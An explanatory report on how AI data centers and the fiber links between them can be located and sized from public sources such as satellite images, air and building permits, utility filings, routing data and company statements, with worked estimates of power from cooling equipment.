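# Mapping AI data centers and the fiber links between them from public sources

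## What is there to map, and which public sources show it?

An AI data center is a building, or a few neighboring buildings under one owner or operator, that houses chips specialized for AI. A group of data center buildings on one site is called a campus. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates for the largest AI data centers, treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. Its list has 96 entries with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. The 96 sites total 19.6 GW with overhead included, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The other common measure of size is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known site by that measure,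 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Companies use these places to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. Training makes the links between sites interesting, because the largest jobs have begun to outgrow any one site. Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's cloud chief, writes in *Infinite scale*, a post about the company's newest data centers, that large training jobs are outpacing the power and space of a single facility. Google has disclosed that it trained Gemini across several data centers, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026). OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), though the exact distances between the sites are not public in either case.

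The network geography of AI training consists of the data centers' locations, the fiber links between them, and the physical routes those links follow. Some people want this information for commercial reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a satellite-based model of data center construction that SemiAnalysis sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Others want the information for regulation. Many proposals for monitoring AI assume that frontier training will stay where governments can find it, in a few enormous data centers or a larger number joined by dedicated fiber, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains.

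### Why two campuses exchange data

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. At each training step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter. When an operator splits the job between two campuses, each campus holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, an arrangement called data parallelism. Because their data differs, the campuses compute different gradients. They combine these gradients and apply the same update to both copies, which keeps the copies from drifting apart. Any delay in the exchange can leave chips idle at both campuses.

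Training across data centers moves too much data for an ordinary internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts one step of a training run on the scale of Meta's Llama at about 6.2 seconds, and its figures imply some 812 GB of gradients in each direction per step. That transfer takes nearly 11 minutes over a 10 Gbps business internet line. Over a single modern optical channel of 800 Gbps, it takes about 8 seconds, which is longer than the step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes 64 such channels on each pair of fiber strands, enough for one pair to move the 812 GB in about an eighth of a second. Distance adds little delay, since light in glass takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km. An owner who controls the fiber can also reserve all of its capacity for training.

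Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have each trained models with billions of parameters over the public internet. The main technique is to let each participant take many training steps alone before synchronizing (up to 500 in one method, with a small loss of quality). Developers also compress the data they send. Epoch AI calculated that, as of December 2025, the largest of these runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier runs. Its analyst doubts that such projects can gather enough chips, but doesn't think bandwidth will limit them. A company that already owns gigawatt-scale campuses has little reason to accept the loss of quality when it can buy fiber.

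Sources disagree more about how far apart the campuses can be. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated training across two sites and recommended a distance of 10 to 100 km. At 1,000 km on standard fiber, the simulated H100 cluster took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. Epoch AI calculated that 23 sites on a 4,800 km network could train one enormous model with a slowdown of at most 5%. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how often the sites synchronize. In the simulation they exchange gradients layer by layer, so light's travel time adds to each step many times, while Epoch AI assumes a single exchange per batch. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and their colleagues all work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and they also find that a faster type of fiber helps. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter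 model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, which favors the more permissive estimate. A mapmaker therefore cannot rule out a link by distance alone.

### One exchange through five layers

Suppose a company splits a batch between two campuses it owns, 1,000 km apart. Inside a building, thousands of chips each compute a piece of the gradient, and a local network adds the pieces up. None of this is visible from outside, but modern AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends onto the roof or the ground around the walls. Backup generators and a substation usually stand close by. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory.

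The gradient leaves the building by cable. On a long route, the cable typically lies in a conduit, a buried pipe or duct that holds one or more fiber cables, often from several companies. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues mapped these conduits across the United States in *InterTubes* (2015), using carriers' maps and public records. Companies share conduits because digging costs far more than the fiber. Epoch AI estimates that burying a route costs about $53,000 per kilometer, while the 120 pairs of fiber strands to go in it, including casing, cost about $6,700 per kilometer. Press releases sometimes give lengths in fiber miles, which misleads many readers because the unit counts each strand separately. One mile of this 120-pair cable is one route mile but 240 fiber miles.

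Dark fiber is installed fiber that a customer leases or buys and then lights with its own equipment. A strand carries no data until it has a laser connected to one end and a receiver to the other. American carriers laid far more fiber than they needed during the telecom boom of the late 1990s, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points to analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could use the unused fiber to join distant training sites. Once lit, the strands form a data center interconnect, a high-capacity link between two data centers. Lighting the strands doesn't change how the conduit looks, so even a perfect map of cables would not show which strands are lit or who lit them.

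Internet routing is the layer with the most public data, but gradient traffic mostly bypasses it. The internet consists of autonomous systems, numbered networks that each follow one routing policy. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach and through which chain of other systems. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), which defines the protocol, notes that these chains are enough to draw a graph of the connections between autonomous systems. Two networks that exchange traffic directly are peering, either over a private connection or at an internet exchange, a shared switching network that links many networks. The place to look for such connections is a colocation facility, a building where many companies house equipment and connect to one another.

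Two campuses with the same owner may well belong to the same AS, in which case the link between them is internal. An AS appears to its neighbors as a single network with a consistent set of reachable destinations, and the owner does not need to announce how its own buildings connect. The campuses still need the ordinary internet for other purposes, such as handling customers' requests, so routing data can provide some information about them.

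The training job is what the company uses all this equipment for. A link between two campuses does not prove that they train a model together. Microsoft describes its dedicated network as a way to move varied work among sites, including the first stage of training, later refinement and the generation of synthetic data. The name on a building also does not prove whose model it is, because the tenant, the company that uses the computers, may be neither the owner nor the operator. Epoch AI reports that the arrangement for a given data center is often secret.

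### Observed, stated and inferred

Claims about these layers come in three grades. A claim is observed if anyone with the same image or measurement can check it, as with a row of cooling units or a reply from a router. It is stated by the operator if the company has put it on record, whether in a press release, a permit application or a database entry. This grade also includes statements by partners with first-hand knowledge, such as the builder or the electric utility. A claim is inferred if someone has reasoned it out from such material. For example, Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated link between the company's sites in those two places, so the link is stated. A claim that it follows a particular highway would be inferred unless a record showed the route.

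Epoch AI already does something similar in its database. It marks chip types and counts as either "Company disclosure" or "Estimate", and it labels owners and users as confident, likely or speculative. An entry from May 2026 lists 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and marks both the type and the number as estimates. They are inferred partly from the observed cooling units, which are slightly larger on the newer buildings than on earlier ones of the same design. That suggests the same number of servers at slightly higher power, which fits the B300, and the date fits the growth in sales of that chip. Without the "Estimate" label, a reader could easily mistake the 100,800 for a company figure.

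An inferred claim can be more reliable than a stated one. A permit can describe a plan that the company later scaled back, in which case a newer satellite image may better show what was built. The grade records where a claim came from, but how far to trust the claim also depends on whether other evidence supports it.

The main public sources line up with the layers as follows.

| Source | Layer | What it can show | Usual grade |
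|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Building | Cleared land, finished roofs, cooling units, generators, substations | Observed |
| Permits | Building, conduit | Backup generators and their capacity, planned buildings, owner; rights-of-way for cable | Stated |
| Utility filings | Building, conduit | Large new electrical loads; corridors that cable shares with other utilities | Stated |
| Fiber maps | Conduit | Cities that a carrier's cables join and, on the better maps, the path between them | Stated |
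| Peering databases | Internet routing | Facilities and exchanges at which a network reports a presence | Stated |
| BGP | Internet routing | Which autonomous systems announce a way to which addresses | Observed |
| Traceroute | Internet routing | Router addresses that answer along the path to a destination | Observed; router locations inferred |

Peering databases belong under "stated" because networks enter their own information. PeeringDB, the best known, describes itself in *The Interconnection Database* as freely available and user-maintained. According to the Internet Society, it also lists the carriers that connect facilities with high-capacity links, but a carrier's presence in a building does not show which customers use its fiber.

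The table has no row for lit fiber or the training job, the layers that would show whether two campuses train a model together. Public records occasionally include a fiber lease. Otherwise, outsiders rely on company announcements or infer these layers from the adjacent ones. The gap already appears in Epoch AI's data, which names an owner of the chips, at some level of confidence, for 86 of its 96 data centers but a user for only 71.

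Combining the sources takes separate work because they share no common identifier. A permit gives an owner and an address, BGP gives an AS number, and a fiber map may give only a line between two cities. Linking all three to the same campus is an inference, even when each piece of evidence is observed or stated. Internet researchers face the same problem when they map the wider network. Carisimo describes his group's study, *A Hop Away From Everywhere*, as part of a wider effort to make maps of the different layers consistent with one another.

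Traceroute is the closest of these methods to the limit of mapping from public sources. Whoever runs it sends a few small packets and records which routers reply and how long the replies take, so it measures only the sender's own packets. A training job that exchanges gradients every few seconds would presumably produce a regular pattern in the traffic on a private link, and someone who could watch that link might learn about the job directly. This report excludes such traffic analysis, which would mean tapping a link or measuring the volume or timing of other people's traffic.

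## How do satellite images reveal an AI data center?

An analyst usually needs a lead on where to look before satellite images are much use. Epoch AI gets its leads from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other organizations' databases, then uses images to find the building and check what it is. A lead can narrow the search to a single county, which an analyst can scan by eye, whereas a whole country has far too many large, flat-roofed buildings to inspect.

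### From a news report to a building

Freshly cleared land can help locate a data center in satellite images, because bare soil stands out from woods and fields even at a scale where buildings are hard to make out. Epoch AI's researchers found a possible site this way in Madison County, Mississippi. The New York Times had alerted them to Amazon data centers in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County. They viewed a large part of the county in Google Earth, noticed a big area of cleared land, and zoomed in to find buildings that could be data centers.

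The cleared land could still have been for warehouses, factories or housing. The researchers then compared the buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the designs matched. Large cloud companies often reuse a design, so one confirmed example helps analysts recognize others. Amazon's ownership is a strong inference because both the news reports and the design match point to the company.

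When the researchers can't find a site by scanning published images, they use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives a more precise address. They also sometimes find other sites by chance. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across sites that belong to Microsoft and to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

The Federation of American Scientists guide to tracking data centers is more pessimistic about this use of images. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's database, considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without a known location. The Madison County case is consistent with this, since the researchers knew the company and the county before they looked. The New Albany finds come closer to discovery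 from scratch, but the researchers were already searching that area for a data center.

### What separates a data center from a warehouse

From above, data centers and warehouses are both large, pale rectangles with flat roofs. The guide's first test is to look along the building's edges. If only trucks and loading areas are visible there, the building is probably a warehouse. Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation around the building suggest a data center.

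The cooling equipment consists of boxy units with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans each, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. This equipment alone shows only that the building gives off a lot of heat, as many factories do. Its absence proves little, because operators generally keep water-cooled chillers indoors.

Backup generators look like thin rectangles without fans, in evenly spaced rows beside the hall. Most burn diesel, and exhaust stacks may stick up from them. A single generator can look like a shipping container, so the regular spacing is a better clue than the shape. Hospitals and other buildings that need uninterrupted power also have backup generators.

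In the United States, a substation usually looks like a gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables. Chinese operators often put a rectangular building over the substation, leaving only the cables visible, and some sites in the United Arab Emirates have indoor substations, possibly because of the heat. Any large user of electricity may need a substation, and one next to a data center may serve a different customer.

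A substation, cooling equipment and backup generators together are a good sign of a data center, which draws a lot of power, turns nearly all of it into heat and has to keep running when the grid fails. A warehouse has little need for any of this equipment on a data center's scale. A factory may well have a substation and cooling, but it seldom has enough generators to back up the whole site.

The three features are more useful for identifying a large data center than for showing that it is used for AI, because ordinary cloud data centers have them too, and other kinds of computing sites may. AI chips use more power per square meter, so unusually dense cooling is a clue, as is a recent construction date. The best evidence of AI use is often the news report or company statement that prompted the search.

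### What coarse and fine images can show

Analysts combine free images with ones they buy. The main free source is Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites that photograph most land about every five days. Companies sell much sharper images from their archives and take new ones to order.

| Images | Supply | Good for | Too coarse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m per pixel | Free and frequent | Dating land clearing and large roofs | Individual cooling units and generators |
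| Commercial, about 50 cm per pixel | Paid; some older images free in Google Earth | Identifying generators, substations and cooling towers | Small fans on chillers |
| Commercial or aerial, 30 cm per pixel or finer | Mostly paid | Counting fans and identifying the type of cooling | Very small external parts |

Epoch AI measured cooling tower fans 5.5 m across at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A fan that size spans about 18 pixels in a 30 cm image but only about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image, where it blends into the roof or ground around it. Data center buildings, however, are large enough to see in Sentinel-2 images. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, with an announced footprint of 100,000 square meters, would cover about 1,000 pixels.

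Ajman also shows what each kind of image contributes. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed earth, which supports the announcement. Only a sharper image, taken a month later, established that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

Satellite images can also cast doubt on a company's account of its progress. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows a building without complete foundations, and according to the guide, the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The guide acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." But the images made the original target of opening by the third quarter of 2025 look implausible, and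 Khazna later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

Coarse images are enough to date construction at many sites. In the self-published study *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 images to track a greenness index. He found a detectable break in the index from construction at 19 sites between 2020 and 2025, and a substantial loss of vegetation at 14. The method presumably works less well in a desert, where there is little vegetation to lose. It also can't distinguish a data center from other construction, so it helps most once an analyst has a candidate site.

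Several companies sell this kind of tracking. SynMax checks over 680 locations every week with satellites and thermal drones, according to its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*. For one data center planned to open in June 2026, SynMax dated land clearing to September 2025 and the first structures to March 2026. The shell was still unfinished in late April, which the firm considered inconsistent with the planned date. The Financial Times used SynMax's data in a report on possible delays at about 40% of AI data center construction sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies developing the sites deny that their projects are behind schedule. An image can show whether a roof was finished on a given day, but predicting a delay also requires estimating how fast crews will complete the remaining work.

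High-resolution images are most useful once the equipment arrives. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI identified the cooling units as air-cooled chillers by counting 24 fans on each. Counts like this are used to estimate the site's power. Images taken during construction show the building's interior before the roof goes on, and the guide suggests that an analyst could estimate the number of rows of computer racks from the foundations.

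Sharp images are expensive, however. The guide lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent image of one site can cost several thousand dollars. Clouds also block the view at any resolution. Many analysts therefore watch a site with Sentinel-2 and buy a sharp image only when something has changed.

### Is the building running?

A finished building may stand idle while its owner waits for chips or electricity. Spinning fans are one sign that it is running. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so anything that moves in between leaves a colored smear in the combined image. Spinning fans can produce these smears, which Epoch AI calls motion artifacts.

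Artifacts on fans in satellite images are most convincing when they appear on many fans and other evidence agrees. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, a page on a Meta site, reports "strong evidence" that two buildings are running, based on artifacts on many fans and cars parked at the entrances. The cars add only a little, since they show that staff are present but not what the computers are doing.

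A few moving fans are harder to interpret, because builders test the cooling before a data center opens. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* lists another Meta site at 0 MW because, although a small number of fans showed artifacts, construction equipment was still there and some of the land was unfinished. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a data center in Hohhot, China, counts a building as operational although only some of its cooling tower fans showed artifacts. The reason seems to be that the structure was complete. Fans that aren't moving don't prove that a building is idle, since it may not need all of its cooling on a cold day. The artifacts can show that a fan is turning but not how fast, so analysts can't work out how hard the computers are working.

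Heat is more direct evidence, since almost all the electricity computers use ends up as heat. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The image's 3.5 m resolution is fine enough to reveal heat from rooftop chillers and transformers, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu said the image showed which cooling systems and substations were under load.

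The company also called this activity "near-real-time", which is misleading. The image came from HotSat-1, a satellite whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* lists the satellite's working life as June to December 2023, so the image was about two years old when SatVu released it in 2025 and could show only that the site was running in 2023.

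A successor, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and has made current images available. UP42's catalog page, *SatVu*, lists daily coverage anywhere in the world at the same 3.5 m resolution, and its sample image shows a data center in Abilene. At that resolution, an analyst could tell a warm row of cooling equipment from a cold one but couldn't count small fans. Sunlight also heats roofs and pavement, so a warm surface by day is weaker evidence than a warm chiller at night. Heat doesn't reveal the type of computing either, so a thermal image alone would not distinguish the bitcoin mine at Rockdale from an AI data center.

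Drones can get closer than satellites. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine whether a data center is running and exactly which cooling and power equipment it has. But someone has to fly a drone near each site, whereas a satellite can photograph places the analyst can't visit.

Together, these signs are good evidence that a building has started up, but much weaker evidence of how much of its capacity is in use. So "operational" in a database entry doesn't necessarily mean the building is running at full capacity.

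### How analysts check a location

The Federation of American Scientists guide tested its methods on two sites whose locations were already known, Ajman and xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. At Colossus, the guide identified three substations in an image. The local electric utility had marked two of them on a satellite image it published. The utility later announced that it was building another substation for the site, which supports the third identification.

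This is a useful check on whether an analyst can recognize the equipment. It doesn't measure how often the method would pick the wrong building in an unfamiliar place, because the author never had to choose among unknown buildings. Likely sources of error include unrelated substations nearby and differences in equipment between companies and countries.

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied the very large data centers that cloud companies operate or rent, known as hyperscale data centers. They started with 675 records from Baxtel, a company that sells data center information, and converted each address into a point on a map. They then looked for a building outline around each point in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map with outlines of more than 64 million US buildings. Finally, they inspected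 aerial and satellite images by hand for large uniform buildings, groups of similar structures and visible electrical equipment.

Of the 675 Baxtel sites, 403 (about 60%) remained. Many of the others could have dropped out for reasons unrelated to whether a data center exists, so the missing 40% is not an error rate for Baxtel's data. The map may have lacked a usable point for the address, or the address may have belonged to another building on the campus. The images and building outlines may also have been older than the data center.

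The remaining 403 are also uncertain. The reviewers judged whether each building could reasonably be a hyperscale data center, knowing that Baxtel had already listed it as one. Baxtel also uses satellite images in its research, so the two checks overlap. A better test would mix in warehouses and factories without telling the reviewers which buildings were which. Guidi and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish AI data centers from general-purpose ones.

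### Can software do the searching?

The Federation of American Scientists guide calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual at present." Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, have since tested software on part of the task. They collected 18,756 sets of satellite images of infrastructure around the world, each covering an area 600 m by 600 m at 10 m resolution, and trained models to sort them by type of infrastructure, including airports, power plants, substations and data centers. To keep the test fair, they divided the world into blocks 200 km wide and tested the models on blocks not used for training.

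The best model achieved an F1 score of 77.6% for data centers. F1 combines precision (P), the share of squares labeled as data centers that really are, with recall (R), the share of real data centers that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The same F1 score can come from different mixes of false alarms and misses. If precision and recall are equal here, the model misses about 22% of the data centers, and about 22% of what it identifies as data centers is something else. At either extreme, one figure is about 37% and the other is zero. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the OpenStreetMap labels, which the researchers did not check worldwide.

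The same model did much worse on substations. Guthrie and colleagues divided these into three types, and no model scored above 46.2% on any of them. The scores are low partly because the types are hard to tell apart, so models might score higher at simply detecting a substation. Still, the results suggest that software can't yet reliably identify substations, one of the three distinguishing features, in free images.

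Radar satellites can see through clouds, but they may not solve the problem. One radar-based model scored 48.8% on data centers, while a related model that used ordinary light scored 71.4%. The researchers prepared the radar data differently from the model's developers, which may explain part of the gap.

Searching a whole county would be harder than this test, because every square in the benchmark was centered on a known piece of infrastructure and none of the categories was for warehouses, housing or empty land. Large warehouses are the obvious concern, since a program that looks for big roofs will find many of them. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) found that their size makes them relatively easy to detect in Sentinel-2 images, although simpler methods can confuse their roofs with the pavement around them.

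Data centers are also rare, so even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a county covers 2,000 square kilometers and contains two data centers. Dividing it into squares of the benchmark's size gives about 5,600, so a program that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about 56 false alarms. If it also flags the two real data centers, an analyst would have to inspect about 58 squares in sharper images. That might be worthwhile, since inspecting all 5,600 would take far longer, but the program would only narrow the search. Neither the guide nor the benchmark gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate for such a search.

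### When a single site defeats the method

Small data centers are hard to identify in satellite images because they may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building. The guide focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, which are more likely to have distinctive equipment outside.

Analysts can still misidentify equipment that is visible in an image. When Epoch AI first examined Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. This led to an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that produced a plausible estimate would have been harder to catch.

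The standard AWS building has no obvious cooling fans outside, but according to Epoch AI, it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. An analyst who required all three features would wrongly reject it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, but existing buildings will remain. Analysts can't count fans on these buildings, but they can still recognize them by comparing their overall design with known examples, as the researchers did in Madison County.

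## What do permits, utility filings and company statements add?

Permits, utility filings and company statements often show who owns a site and how large it will become. Satellite images show what stands there now, but seldom its owner or planned size. A company needs permission to build, a supply of electricity and often a tax break, and each request leaves a record. But agencies collect these records for their own purposes. An air regulator asks about exhaust, for example, so an analyst has to use the information about generators to make inferences about the computers.

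### Air permits

Diesel backup generators pollute the air when they run, so a data center normally needs an air permit for them. The developer or operator applies to a state or local agency, usually before the generators arrive. Epoch AI gets at least the number of generators and the capacity of each from such a permit. The application often also includes blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings, so it can describe a data center before there is anything to photograph.

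The total capacity of the backup generators listed in a permit gives a first estimate of a site's peak power, because operators often buy enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak. For example, 50 generators of 3 MW each suggest a peak of 150 MW. The estimate is too high if some of the generators are spares, and too low if the operator backs up only part of the site, which Epoch AI increasingly finds at the largest AI data centers. The pollution limits in a permit can't replace the generator count. In Oregon, they cover regular maintenance, about 12 hours a year, according to OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026).

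Access varies from place to place. Virginia publishes the air permits it has issued, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by the market research firm Cleanview. But the Sierra Club complains in *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* that the state permits generators with almost no public notice or comment.

To map data centers, the news outlet Business Insider requested generator permits from all 50 states and Washington, DC. It took each data center's location and owner from the permits and estimated electricity use from the number and type of generators. The first version of the map had more than 1,200 sites, according to *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Janosov, 2026), which uses the map as a starting point. An update, *See if there's a data center near you* (2026), has 1,416 sites in 45 states and Washington, DC. It covers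 permits issued through December 2025, so some of the sites had been approved but not finished.

Companies' own data center counts are sometimes lower and sometimes higher than Business Insider's. Meta says it has 28 US data centers rather than 38, and that some of the others are offices. Business Insider included them because their permits carried industry codes associated with data centers, and it estimates that they account for only 0.2% of the electricity used by Meta's sites. Equinix, which runs colocation facilities, says it had 79 data centers built or under construction, but Business Insider found permits for only 56. Another operator, QTS, says its current electricity use is below the estimates, which project future use.

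The estimates are worst at some of the largest AI sites. A developer who builds a power plant for a data center may not install any diesel generators. Business Insider acknowledges that, for this reason, xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, appear far too small in the estimates.

National totals also depend heavily on what the analyst includes. Digital Today reports that Business Insider estimated 224.3 and 358.8 TWh a year for the whole set, apparently the low and high ends of a range. That is an average of about 26 to 41 GW if every permitted site operates. Janosov used the earlier version of the set to estimate the current load of areas with hyperscale data centers and got 4.5 to 5.0 GW, which he calls a conservative lower bound.

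Sources disagree even on the number of U.S. data centers. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker*, which relies largely on permits, lists 1,695 operational sites. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) gives more than 3,000, using a commercial database called Data Center Map. Neither total is limited to AI data centers. Kadoa's count is also lower in Texas, with 172 sites to Pew's 296, but in Virginia it tracks 591 sites, while Pew counts 398 in operation. Kadoa's higher figure in Virginia may be partly due to the permits published there, though the two trackers may also count the buildings on a campus differently.

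### Permits for private power plants

Gas turbines normally need an air permit too, whether they are the main supply or a backup. The application gives the number and size of the turbines, so it is especially useful at sites without diesel generators. Business Insider found at least 20 permits for power plants intended for data centers. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to data centers.

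The permit may be in a different place from the data center's other records. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) reports that developers often choose land just outside areas with poor air quality, which have stricter rules. Four gas projects lie within a few miles of the boundary around Dallas–Fort Worth. An analyst who searches only the data center's county could miss the plant that powers it.

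### Building, water and grid records

Developers apply to a city or county for building permits as construction proceeds, so permits help distinguish projects that are going ahead from those that exist only in press releases. Kadoa lists 114 sites with permits that indicate construction is under way. But a permit doesn't oblige a company to finish on time. Epoch AI reports that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025.

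Water permits can describe a site's cooling system, but they are easy to misread. A flow in gallons per minute may refer to the water circulating through the equipment or to the much smaller amount that evaporates. Even a large site may use little water if it cools with air.

A developer who needs a lot of electricity asks the local utility for a connection, often years before the data center opens. The utility may then report the expected demand to a regulator or grid operator. Epoch AI has used a 2024 list of new loads from MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. These records show how much power was requested, but not necessarily who requested it or the exact site. They can also include projects that are never built, since a developer may approach several utilities about the same data center. Kadoa reports large-load filings separately from sites that have permits.

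There is no national list of data centers to download. Cleanview tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects, but it has found no equivalent public queue for data centers. Federal rules may make the records more uniform. In *data center siting strategies* (2026), an alert from May, the law firm Nixon Peabody expected federal action by the end of June on grid connections for loads of at least 20 MW, and described a mandatory national survey as pending. Neither the action nor the survey would automatically make data on individual sites public.

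### Tax agreements, securities filings and company statements

Developers often negotiate tax breaks before construction, and local authorities may publish the application or the final agreement. These documents can name the owner and describe the promised investment. Occasionally they list the chips, which air permits don't need to do. xAI's cluster in Atlanta had 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 1,448 older A100 chips, according to Globaia's *datacenter buildout*. The numbers come from documents submitted to Fulton County's development authority and obtained by Business Insider. However, applicants have a reason to make their projects sound large, and the equipment may change before it arrives.

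Listed companies file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), plus notices of major events such as large contracts. According to Construction Dive, Cleanview's sources include SEC filings and investor presentations. The landlord's filings may be more useful than the tenant's, because a lease that Microsoft considers too small to mention could be the landlord's most important contract of the year. But filings often combine many sites into one figure, so an investment total may not show where the money went.

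Companies also volunteer information. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. A contractor has discussed its work on Hyperion, and Elon Musk posts about xAI's Colossus data centers on X. Companies release these statements when it suits them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that they often describe the finished campus without explaining how much of it will open at each stage.

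Plans don't reliably show what a company will build. In that same November 2025 post, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Its more recent list gives the site about 1.1 million.

Even a precise chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200 chips. A report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could mean 50,000, 100,000 or 3.6 million B200 chips, depending on whether it counts chips, superchips or servers. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean 50,000, and it checks other evidence in each case.

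### From cooling equipment to megawatts

If no record gives the size of a data center, an analyst can estimate it from the cooling equipment, since the computers can't run for long on more power than the cooling can handle. Epoch AI built its model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of a unit indicate how much heat the unit can remove. The rest is a short calculation:

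IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment that isn't part of the computers. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. By default, it uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

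One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model gives each tower a capacity of about 30.1 MW, for a total of 210.5 MW. A permit document states the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which provides a separate check. By industry convention, each 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

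144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The results differ by less than 1%. A refrigeration ton is smaller than a cooling-tower ton, so someone who used refrigeration tons by mistake would get about 169 MW from the same permit.

The towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat, a figure between IT power and total facility power. At Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, that heat is between 1 and 1.2 times the IT power. The building's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 MW, assuming that none of the towers are spares.

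Omaha is one of only two cases where Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity, and its model's estimates were almost exact in both. The model's other estimates were between 77% and 118% of reference values based on less direct evidence, such as chip counts. These comparisons probably make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the reference data after finding larger errors. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it.

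Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW for a site, the true value is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW data center from a 1 GW one, but not to rank two sites of similar size.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI mistook Fairwater's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it removes far more heat per fan than equipment that only blows air over pipes. The estimate therefore assigned too much capacity to each unit, which a correct fan count would not have fixed. A permit that names the equipment can prevent this mistake.

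### From chips to megawatts and back

An analyst who knows which chips are in a building can estimate its power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

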